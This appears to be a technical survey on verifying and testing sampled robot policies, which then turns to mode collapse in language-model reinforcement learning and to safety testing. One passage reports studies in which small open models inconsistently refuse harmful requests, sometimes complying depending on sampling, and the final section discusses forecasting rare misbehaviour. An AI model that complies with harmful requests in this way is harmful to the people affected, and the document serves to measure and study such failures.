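Searches of preprints posted since January 2025 found no proof of either property for a diffusion or flow policy that samples its noise. The searches covered formal verification of diffusion policies, reachability analysis of flow-matching policies, and set propagation through denoising steps with bounded noise. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists tools for feedforward, convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, but none for diffusion or flow policies.

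The closest result is *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examines how far a robot arm's actions can change when its camera shifts by up to one degree and one millimetre along each axis. The policy is much easier to analyse than most flow policies because it takes a single flow step, uses a small network, and starts from a compressed camera image instead of random noise. Without random noise, each observation leads to only one possible action chunk. The proof does not cover the large image network, whose output is summarised in 32 numbers.

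They then pass a zonotope through the policy. A zonotope is a region built from a centre and a set of line segments. It represents which quantities vary together, which avoids the error with the two copies of *x*. During training, they penalise the policy if the resulting region of actions is too wide. After this training, the proved region was typically about 16 times as wide as the largest change found by a deliberate attack. For policies trained in three other ways, it was more than 500 times as wide.

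Even the narrower region was too loose for the final guarantee, which instead comes from 200 trial starts. With at least 99% probability, no action component in the tested states changes by more than 0.111 in the robot's command units for a new start and a random camera shift. The figure for ordinary fine-tuning was 0.191, and both figures are medians over three training runs. The guarantee limits how much a camera shift changes the action but does not show that the original action was safe.

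### How large a network can be

The control networks in the 2026 verification competition are small. Those for aircraft collision avoidance have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and one benchmark for the stability of neural controllers has a network with 275 parameters. Verifiers also attempt much larger image networks, and Ladner and colleagues list some with up to 138 million parameters. A robot policy with 3 billion parameters is about 22 times the size of the largest of these. A flow version of such a policy may also run its network ten times per chunk of actions, while a competition question usually concerns a single evaluation over a limited set of inputs.

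Repeated decisions make verification harder even when the policy is deterministic. Marzari and colleagues report that the bounds become more conservative as the horizon grows, and that verification over many steps still has no standard benchmarks. Even verifying a single decision is NP-hard for common networks, so the worst-case time probably grows exponentially with network size.

Policies are easier to verify when they are trained with the verifier in mind. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) computed bounds on a vehicle's future positions during training and penalised the policy when those bounds were wide. Using networks with hidden layers of 16 to 48 units, they proved that a simulated wheeled robot avoids two obstacles over 24 steps and that a simulated drone avoids two over 20 steps. In another test, two policies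 behaved almost identically, but the one trained with the stronger penalty had much tighter bounds.

They also show how a short calculation can give a permanent guarantee. In one case, every position the robot could reach at step 23 lay inside the region calculated for step 22, so the robot can never leave that region once it has entered, and the proof needs no further steps. All these policies have one action per state. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to the continuous motion between commands.

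### A certificate instead of a map of regions

A different kind of proof avoids dividing the states into regions and following them forward. It looks for a certificate, which is a function V(s) with three properties: it is never negative, it is at least 1 in every failure state, and its expected value never increases from one step to the next:

E[V(s′) | s] ≤ V(s).

The probability of ever failing from state *s* is then at most V(s). If it were higher, the failures alone would raise the expected value above V(s), which would violate the third property.

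Suppose a vehicle drives beside a long barrier, and at each step its policy moves one unit away from the barrier with probability 0.9 and one unit towards it with probability 0.1. Let V = 9^−x, where *x* is the distance from the barrier. The expected next value is

0.9 × 9^−(x+1) + 0.1 × 9^−(x−1) = (0.1 + 0.9) × 9^−x = V(x),

so the third property holds. At the barrier V is 1. A vehicle that starts three units away therefore has at most a 1 in 729 chance of ever hitting it, however long it drives. An interval Markov decision process that unfolds the run step by step would cover only a fixed number of steps.

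Real problems rarely have such a simple formula. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a loop between two programs. One trains a neural network to satisfy the conditions at sampled states, and the other searches the whole state space for a state where the network breaks them. Any such state goes into the training set, and the proof is complete when the search shows that none exists. In the barrier example, V falls by a factor of nine with each unit of distance, but its logarithm is a straight line, which is easier for a network to learn. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) uses certificates in this logarithmic form.

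The conditions apply whether the randomness comes from the world or from the policy, so certificates can in principle be used for policies that sample their actions. With a diffusion policy, however, checking the third property means bounding the average of V over all noise draws, after all the denoising steps. A certificate removes the need for the map of regions, but the verifier must still account for the noise and the repeated denoising passes. Current examples are also small. The neural certificates in the 2026 competition have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

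### Ways round the problem

Engineers can also change what they are trying to prove.

| What to verify | What the proof covers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The policy with fixed noise, or its most probable action | Every run from the chosen starts | Random choice between modes |
| The policy with truncated noise | Every action that the allowed draws can produce | The excluded draws |
| A simpler copy of the policy | The copy | A proof about the original |
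| The safety filter | Every action the robot executes | Any claim about the policy's own choices |

The calculation is considerably simpler when the policy always chooses the same action in a given state. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) describes an earlier method for such policies, in a setting where the hardware sometimes fails to carry out the command. The method splits each region into pieces until the policy chooses the same action throughout each piece. The fault probabilities are known and constant within a piece, so the model needs no intervals. In the two-step example, always taking the more probable action prevents every collision.

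A flow policy with fixed noise still runs its network several times, but it no longer has random inputs. It is also continuous in the state, so in a layout where no continuous policy is safe, it will fail from some starting state and no proof of safety exists. An engineer who keeps several noise vectors as alternatives needs a separate proof for each. A proof that covers only complete runs with one vector does not show that the robot can safely change vectors during a run, unless the new vector's proof covers the states where the change could happen.

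Truncating the noise keeps the sampling but limits each noise value to a range, such as −4 to 4. A single value falls outside that range 0.006% of the time. At least one value falls outside in 0.4% of draws for a chunk with 70 noise values, and in 36% of draws for a diffusion policy with 7,000. Widening the range to ±6 cuts the 36% to about 0.001%, but a wider range gives looser bounds. If the robot discards draws outside the range and samples again, the proof covers everything it does. Otherwise, the probability of a draw outside the range has to be counted as possible failure.

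When a policy has two modes, the draws that hit the obstacle are near zero, so cutting off the extremes does not remove them. In the steering example, the sampler would also have to reject draws within 0.06 of zero, about 5% of the total. Every remaining draw would then pass the obstacle on one side or the other. The boundary between left and right moves as the vehicle moves, so an interval that works for one state may have to change for another.

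A simpler copy of the policy is easier to analyse but may behave differently. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) trains decision trees to imitate neural policies, verifies the trees and then runs the original networks in simulation. The trees had a collision rate of 0.3%, compared with 0.2% for the networks, and reached every target less often (43.8% against 48.2%). The proof applies only to the trees, and the evidence that the networks behave similarly comes from 10,000 simulated episodes. A tree that disagrees with its network in 1% of decisions could disagree at least once in up to a fifth of all 20-step runs.

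Verifying the filter does not require analysing the policy, so the size of the policy network and the number of denoising steps don't matter. Römer and colleagues take this approach with PACS, their braking filter. If the filter is itself a learned network, as many are, that network must be verified. A filter's guarantee holds for any policy, including an untrained one that outputs random commands, so it provides no evidence about the policy itself.

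## How much testing does a sampled policy need?

VINE's flow policy succeeded in all 20 real-robot trials of inserting a plug. A policy with a true failure rate of 14% would still succeed 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. The trials therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 14%.

In general, a policy that fails with probability *p* has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of *n* clean runs in a row. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

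p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the bound 3/n is minus the natural logarithm of 0.05. A bound of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and a bound of one in a thousand takes about 4,700 runs. The formula does not depend on the size of the network, so engineers can test diffusion and flow policies that are far too large for formal bounds. However, the runs must be independent, and engineers must choose the number of runs in advance.

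### Small risks over many decisions

Suppose a policy makes a fatal choice with probability 0.0001 each time it samples, independently of its other choices. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one fatal choice is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. To keep that chance to one in a thousand, the probability of a fatal choice at each decision must be at most one in a million.

Testing single decisions instead of whole runs does not reduce the amount of testing. To bound the risk per decision at one in a million, the 3/n rule requires 3 million clean decisions, as many as 3,000 clean runs contain. Sampling less often can reduce the risk of a run. With action chunks of ten steps, the policy makes only 100 draws per run, and the chance of a fatal one falls to 1%, provided that each draw is no riskier than before. In practice, risk is also concentrated in a few states, such as the approach to an obstacle,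 rather than spread evenly across draws.

### Bad starts and bad draws

A run can fail because the robot started somewhere the policy cannot handle, or because the policy sampled a bad action. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) names both as sources of uncertainty in robot tests. Of these two, only the first applies to deterministic policies.

Let q(s) be the chance of failure from start *s*, averaged over the policy's draws. One run from each of many random starts estimates only the average of *q*. The table compares two policies that both fail 2% of the time, in a simulator with no other randomness.

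| Expected result | Policy that always fails from 2% of starts | Policy that fails 2% of the time from every start |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 10,000 runs, one per start | 200 | 200 |
| Starts that fail twice, with two runs from each of 10,000 | 200 | 4 |
| Failures in 50 runs from a start that has already failed | 50 | 1 |

The share of starts that fail twice estimates the average of *q*². Subtracting the square of the average of *q* gives the variance of *q*, which measures how much the risk depends on the start. The variance is 0.0196 for the policy with bad starts and zero for the other. An engineer can retrain on bad starts or keep the robot away from them, but has to change the sampling to address bad draws, for example by holding the noise constant.

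Repeating runs from the same starting states cannot replace testing from new ones. If an engineer runs a deterministic policy 300 times from each of ten starting states in a deterministic simulator, the 3,000 runs give no more information than ten. If all ten succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26%. On a real robot, sensor noise also varies between runs, so even a deterministic policy may succeed in some runs and fail in others from the same starting state. A simulator can separate this effect from the policy's own randomness by replaying the same disturbances with new policy noise.

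### What random runs miss

A mode that appears once in a thousand runs has a 61% chance of not appearing in 500. Testing can just as easily miss a thin region of unsafe starting states, such as the strip less than a centimetre wide in Zou and colleagues' vehicle experiment. After 3,000 runs without a failure, an engineer can say that such failures are rare overall but can't say where they occur.

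Finding every state a system can reach is much harder than bounding how often it fails. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study methods that simulate runs from random starts and use the endpoints to estimate the set of reachable states. Many of these methods bound only the probability of the states they leave out, so they can miss a thin or separate part of the set entirely. Others bound the error relative to the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains the set. If a vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side, that region would include the gap between the two routes.

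Liu and colleagues instead require every reachable state to lie within a distance *r* of the estimate, and every point of the estimate to lie within *r* of a reachable state. In the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms, the number of runs must grow as

(e^(μT) R/r)^d / (ρκ).

Here *d* is the number of state variables, *R* is the size of the starting region, and e^(μT) limits how far trajectories spread apart by time *T*. κ is smaller for regions with sharper corners, and ρ is smaller if the sampling neglects some starting states.

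Suppose that trajectories do not spread, the corners are no sharper than those of a box, sampling is even, and *r* is a twentieth of *R*. For 95% reliability, the lower bound is about 460 runs with two state variables, 184,000 with four and 74 million with six. This bound applies to any method that uses only the endpoints of independent random runs. Methods that use a model of the system, or choose each start based on earlier results, may need fewer.

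In one of the experiments, the starts lay in nine separate squares, which resemble the separate modes of a policy. At one level of accuracy, a single sample covered a square, so the estimate was complete once every square had been sampled. In 95% of trials, 45 samples were enough. Similarly, if a policy has nine equally likely modes, 44 runs give a 95% chance of seeing them all, but a 95% chance of seeing a single mode with a probability of 1% requires 299 runs.

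In tests on a simulated robot arm, halving the error took about 8 times as many samples with four state variables and about 25 times as many with eight. Liu and colleagues also moved half of the starting points in directions likely to give extreme endpoints. At 3,000 samples, this cut the error by 59% with four variables but by only 13% with eight. Such a search can expose failures that random runs miss, but its runs are not independent, so the engineer still needs separate random runs for the 3/n bound.

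### Stopping early

An engineer who checks the results after every run and stops when they look good will accept lucky streaks as evidence. Sequential tests allow for these checks. N-SCORE, the test that Snyder and colleagues propose, compares a new policy with an old one by updating a measure of evidence *X*, which starts at 1:

X ← X · [1 + ξ (r_new − r_old)].

The scores r_new and r_old come from one run of each policy and lie between 0 and 1. The stake ξ, also between 0 and 1, can depend on earlier runs but not on the current pair. If the new policy is no better, the expected value of *X* never rises, so *X* has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The engineer can therefore stop and accept the new policy as soon as *X* reaches 20. With a stake of 0.5, eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds are enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6. The certificates that bound a policy's probability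 of ever failing rely on the same reasoning.

Snyder and colleagues applied several tests to recorded comparisons on five simulated and five real tasks. STEP and WSR are earlier sequential methods. Partial credit counts the subtasks a robot completes.

| Test | Scoring | Simulated runs needed | Real runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | Either | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP | Success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
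| N-SCORE | Success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| WSR | Partial credit | 604 | 260 |
| N-SCORE | Partial credit | 598 | 286 |

With partial credit, N-SCORE needed 70% fewer simulated runs and 43% fewer real ones. Most of that reduction comes from the partial credit, since WSR did about as well with it. However, a policy that completes more subtasks is not necessarily safer.

Early stopping helps much less with rare failures, because an engineer can stop early to reject a bad policy but not to approve a good one. The engineer could use the same scheme to test the claim that a policy fails in at least one run in a thousand, dividing *X* by 0.999 after each clean run and setting it to zero after a failure. *X* would then reach 20 after 2,995 clean runs, about as many as the 3/n rule requires.

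### Testing while training

Failures found in testing can also guide further training. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train a deterministic policy on a small set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a series of disturbances. They then test it on new random scenarios. If the policy fails in any of these, they add the failed scenarios to the training set, retrain the policy and restart the test from zero. If it fails in none, they enlarge the region of permitted starting states and repeat the process.

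A pass means, with 99% confidence, that the policy breaks a safety limit or misses its performance target in at most 1% of scenarios. By the argument behind the 3/n rule, this takes 459 runs without either failure (log 0.01/log 0.99, rounded up). The final region was 6.14 times the size of the mathematically certified one for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times the size for a quadrotor. If these ratios compare volumes, both final regions are only about 57% wider along each axis on average, because the cart has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve.

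Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. If 20 successive policies each failed slightly more than 1% of the time, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one passed. Requiring 757 clean runs per attempt would bring that chance back to 1%.

### Turning past errors into a threshold

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to limit its future ones, whatever the shape of their distribution. Suppose a model predicts how close a robot will come to a person during a run. The basic recipe, as Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, describe it, has four steps:

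1. Set aside *n* calibration runs that played no part in training.
2. Score each run by the size of the error, here the difference between the predicted and actual distance.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the scores. The threshold *q* is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new run, report the prediction plus or minus *q*.

The true distance lies in this interval with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.1, for example, *q* is the 90th smallest score. The new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the calibration scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

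This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the runs would not change their joint probability. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive moments of one run generally are not. A simple remedy is to calibrate each moment separately and divide the permitted error among them. For a run of 20 moments, covering all of them with 90% probability then requires 99.5% coverage at each, which takes at least 199 calibration runs and often gives very wide intervals. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues instead give each whole run one score, its largest weighted error at any moment.

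### One interval for each mode

Suppose a vehicle clears an obstacle by 0.5 to 0.7 metres when it passes on the left, but overlaps it by 0.1 to 0.3 metres when it tries to pass on the right. A single clearance interval covering both modes runs from −0.3 to 0.7 metres, which is valid but useless for choosing a side. A separate interval for each mode would show that only passing on the left is safe.

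*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) presents GenQPM, a monitor that gives a separate interval of safety margins for each mode. A diffusion model generates many possible futures from the current state, and a classifier sorts them by mode. For each mode, the monitor takes the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the safety margin, then adjusts it using calibration runs from that mode alone.

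The table shows the average width of the intervals, with overlaps between modes counted once, and how often the true margin fell inside them. The target was 90% for every mode.

| Simulated task | Width, single interval | Width, one per mode | Coverage, by mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three stable levels | 23.2 | 10.8 | 90–91% |
| Crossroads, right turn forbidden | 15.4 | 7.4 | 95–100% |
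| Crossroads, keeping clear of a car | 10.0 | 11.9 | 87–94% |
| Crossroads with a pedestrian | 15.0 | 8.5 | 93–97% |
| Room with obstacles | 1.1 | Infinite | 86–90% |

Separate intervals for each mode helped when some modes were safe and others were not. They helped little in the car-avoidance task, where every mode was safe. In the room with obstacles, coverage was only 86% and 88% for the two rarest modes, although Cairoli and colleagues state that it always met the target. With 200 test starts, chance may account for part of the shortfall.

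The infinite widths also came from rare modes, for which the monitor had too few examples. At a 90% target, a mode with fewer than nine calibration runs has no finite threshold. An infinite interval correctly reflects the lack of data on that mode, but that may be the mode an engineer most needs information about. The experiments used paths from a conventional route planner, so they do not show how well the monitor would predict the behavior of a trained diffusion policy.

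### A calibrated shield for a diffusion policy

A conformal threshold can also determine when to block an action. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot arm tilting an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice. A diffusion policy trained to spill proposed chunks of 16 actions. A learned model predicted the outcome of each chunk and estimated the probability of a spill. A shield stopped the robot if this estimate reached the threshold.

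To set the threshold, Kim and colleagues let the policy spill rice 50 times and recorded the estimate for each chunk that caused a spill. They aimed to let through at most 12% of such chunks, so they used the sixth-lowest estimate, as the conformal rule requires. The threshold was 0.02 for a model that used only a camera and 0.24 for one that also used a touch sensor. The camera could not show whether the bottle was full, and the camera-only model had given more than half of the spills a probability below 20%.

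| Shield | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: allowed to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 7 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Camera and touch | 7 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Both shields let through 14% of the spills, close to the 12% target. Calibration made up for the weaker model's poor estimates, but in doing so it blocked most of the harmless pours.

The guarantee limits the share of all dangerous actions that the shield allows, but a large share of the allowed actions can still be dangerous. The camera-only shield allowed 16 pours, and seven of them spilled. With the touch sensor, the shield allowed 37 pours, and seven spilled.

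Each run ended when the shield intervened, so until then the robot behaved as it had during calibration. A shield that corrected the action and let the robot continue could lead it into situations the calibration runs never covered.

### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that the robot will meet the same conditions in use as in testing. Changing the policy breaks this assumption, so engineers have to retest after any fine-tuning. A new object can break it too, so Cairoli and colleagues recalibrate their monitor whenever another car or a pedestrian enters the scene. People may also adapt to the robot, for example by learning which side it usually takes.

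A change of policy is easier to correct for than a change of environment, because the engineer may know how the action probabilities have changed. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) starts with runs from a policy known to be safe and weights each outcome by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose the action that led to it. Suppose the safe policy passes left and right equally often, and scrapes the obstacle in 2% of left passes and 1% of right passes. If the new policy goes left 90% of the time, left passes get a weight of 1.8 and right passes a weight of 0.2, so its estimated scrape rate is 1.9%. If this exceeds the permitted risk, the method limits how far the new policy can depart from the safe one.

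Calculating the weights requires action probabilities, which are hard to compute for diffusion and flow policies. Prinster and colleagues tested the approach on tasks such as medical question answering and the design of biological molecules, not on robots. They also assume the environment stays the same.

An old bound may still be useful after the environment changes, if the change is limited. Suppose 3,000 runs without a failure gave a bound of 0.1%, and new conditions make every kind of run at most ten times as likely as in testing. The failure rate is then at most ten times the old bound, or 1%. If every test took place on a dry floor, no such multiple exists for a wet one, and the failure rate there could be anything from 0% to 100%.

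## Do the same trade-offs appear in language models?

A language model is also a policy that samples its actions. At each step, it gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary and samples one. Because it chooses from a list, it can favour both "left" and "right" and give almost no probability to anything else, without a mixture of bell curves or a denoising chain. It is therefore already an expressive policy, but it is an open question whether training with rewards preserves the alternatives it starts with.

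A language model also takes its own earlier words as input, so it avoids the swerving of a robot that resamples which side to pass on at every step. Once the model has written "pass on the left", the rest of the answer can follow from that choice.

### What the penalty preserves

Reinforcement learning usually starts from an existing model, called the reference, and often includes a penalty for moving away from it. For a complete answer *y* with reward R(y), the objective is

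maximise E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL term and collecting the logarithms gives an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses:

E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), with π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)/Z.

Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. As in the maximum-entropy case, π* is the best policy because it makes the last KL term zero. Its formula is the maximum-entropy one with each answer's original probability as an extra factor.

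Dividing the probabilities of two answers removes Z:

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × exp((R(A) − R(B))/β).

Suppose the original model prefers answer A to answer B by 9 to 1.

| Reward of A | Reward of B | Odds of A to B, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 198,000 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 8.1 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 1 to 2,400 |

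If the two answers have equal rewards, the preference stays at 9 to 1 no matter how weak the penalty is. With β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer by about 22,000.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base the title claim of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on these two cases. Equal rewards are standard in mathematics and programming, where a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then never raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one. Where rewards vary, developers often set β as low as 0.001, and a reward gap of 0.1 then multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by more than 10⁴³. In both cases, a policy with little variety can be the correct solution to the objective, so better optimisation would not help.

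*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because π* gives some probability to every answer the reference allows. π* does give each of these answers some probability, but an answer with odds of 1 in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice.

### Equally good answers can still drift apart

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. They tried several penalty strengths and random seeds. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended with the model writing only one of the two numbers. In most of them it was 1, which the original model was more likely to write.

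The formula for π* does not fully explain this result. The optimum would keep the original model's odds of 1 versus 2, so the runs that settled on 2 moved away from those odds. Some of the loss must come from the path that training takes.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation. It treats training as a series of very small steps that raise the average reward, and derives how the odds between two outcomes change:

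d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where *p* is an outcome's current probability and *a* is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one gets the larger push.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 45% of the time, a second correct answer 5% of the time, and wrong answers the other 50%. If training follows this equation with no penalty, the odds between the two correct answers grow from 9 to 1 to about 80 to 1 by the time errors have fallen to 1%. The odds change mainly while the model is still learning to avoid wrong answers, because once errors disappear, every remaining answer earns the average reward.

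### Which stage of training loses the variety

Reinforcement learning is only one stage in training a modern language model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through each stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

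| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 | not used |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | −4 | −23 | not used |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 | 93 |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect this narrow source is the cause. Instruct had more varied sources, but comparing it with Think doesn't isolate their effect, because Instruct's imitation stage started from the Think model, which had already lost variety. Robot policies can lose modes in imitation for a related reason, when their data contain only one action for each observation.

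Reinforcement learning had some large effects that are not visible in the averages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it removed 37% of the original diversity from the Instruct version. RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but was much less reliable, with 50–61% of GSM8K answers correct on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so the correct answers had also become more alike. On one programming test, less than 10% of the drop remained.

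### Entropy counts mistakes and wordings too

Researchers usually monitor variety during training with the average entropy of the next token. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, show why this can mislead. If a checker marks each complete answer Y as right or wrong, the entropy of the answers splits exactly into three parts:

H(Y) = H(right or wrong) + P(right) H(Y | right) + P(wrong) H(Y | wrong).

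The entropy of the right answers splits again, into variety in which solution method the model uses and variety in how it words each method. In the invented example below, all options within a group are equally likely.

| Model | Right answers | Methods among right answers | Wordings per method | Different wrong answers | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2 | 10 | 100 | 4.49 |
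| After training, version A | 100% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| After training, version B | 100% | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2.30 |

Version B has more than three times the entropy of version A, but it has lost a method and A has not.

Yu and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six reinforcement-learning objectives. Entropy did not predict accuracy. One objective drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of a set of mathematics problems. In all 12 trained models, token entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, so some of the entropy that training removes comes from wrong answers. The number of distinct correct methods fell at least slightly in every trained model where they could measure it. Each configuration had only one training run, so small differences between objectives could be due to chance.

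Earlier work found a simpler relationship. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes a formula that researchers fitted to training runs,

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is performance, H is entropy, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. It implies that a model gains performance by using up entropy and reaches a ceiling of b − a when none is left. The two findings are compatible if entropy and performance move together within a run but the constants differ between objectives.

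Preserving entropy can still help. Two methods do this by limiting the updates responsible for most entropy loss. verl's *Recipe*, which documents them, reports average gains over GRPO, a standard algorithm, of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Yu and colleagues tried one of these methods, Clip-Cov. It gave the best average accuracy at 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps.

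Low entropy may also make models harder to trust. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models that lose more entropy are worse calibrated, so their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

A single accuracy figure can hide the loss of methods. Suppose the original model has a 30% chance per try of solving each of 90 problems out of 100, while the trained model always solves 80 of them and never solves the rest. With one try per problem, the original averages 27 and the trained model scores 80. With 64 tries, the original scores 90 and the trained model still scores 80. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore recommends reporting success on one try together with success on many.

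### Rewarding the rarer good answers

The odds formula also shows how to keep several answers. For A and B to be equally likely at the optimum, B needs an extra reward of β log 9, or 0.022 when β = 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues use this in an algorithm called MARA. Among the answers above a quality threshold, it picks the one that was most likely under the original model, then adjusts the rewards of the others so that they all end up equally probable.

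In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often. On creative questions, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the better of two MARA versions gave an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.0 for GRPO. A separate reward model also scored MARA's answers higher. However, the two methods' answers were equally diverse when measured by distance in meaning, and both were less diverse than the original model's.

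*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* introduces IPS-GRPO, which removes the extra reinforcement that common answers get during training by dividing each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the current batch. The policy then converges to giving each answer a probability proportional to its reward. The table shows what share of the valid answers each method found on three reasoning tasks with several solutions.

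| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Working out causes from experiments | 16% | 44% |
| Reconstructing a 3D shape | 32% | 90% |
| Finding logical rules | 10% | 61% |

The method has to recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for a causal diagram and hard for an essay.

Both methods depend heavily on the reward being correct. If a checker wrongly passes a harmful answer that the original model almost never gave, MARA's ideal solution makes that answer as likely as each of the good ones, whereas the ordinary objective would have left it rare. Robot policies carry a similar risk when a safety critic wrongly approves an action.

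### Refusals that change with the random draw

A language model should refuse harmful requests every time, so variety in its responses to them is a fault. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how consistently four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refuse such requests. Larsen gave each model 876 harmful requests and sampled 20 responses to each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

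Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, each token's probability becomes proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. Odds of 9 to 1 stay the same at T = 1 and become 81 to 1 at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the model always takes the most probable token.

Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 responses. With the temperature held fixed, an average of 7.8% did so at T = 0 and 19.4% at T = 1. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable.

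These figures overstate the danger somewhat. Many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer, and when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of unstable requests fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The labelling model was also inconsistent. For one tested model, it gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests that had produced five identical responses.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the models fully deterministic, probably because of rounding differences in the graphics processors. One model produced identical text with all five seeds for 73% of requests, and another for only 18%. A low temperature also makes the most likely response even more likely, even if that response is to comply. The most consistent of the four models refused least often, at 78.5%, while one of the least consistent refused 92.5% of the time. Safety tests therefore need to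 report both consistency and refusal rate.

Larsen also checked how often a single response matched the majority label for the same request. For one model, it did so 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. All four models are small, and the results may not apply to larger ones.

### One in a million, a hundred million times

A robot may make a few thousand trips, but people may use a language model hundreds of millions of times. If the model misbehaves with a probability of one in a million per use, developers should expect about 100 cases in 100 million uses. By the 3/n rule, they would need 3 million test runs without misbehavior to show that the rate is no higher than one in a million.

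The failures may also be concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 produces the behaviour 10% of the time and the others never do. The overall rate is still one in a million, but a test with 1,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of including no dangerous ones.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such cases from a small test. They use the fact that a prompt can have a measurable chance of causing a behaviour even if the behaviour has not yet appeared. The method has four steps:

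1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability *p* that the model's response shows the behaviour.
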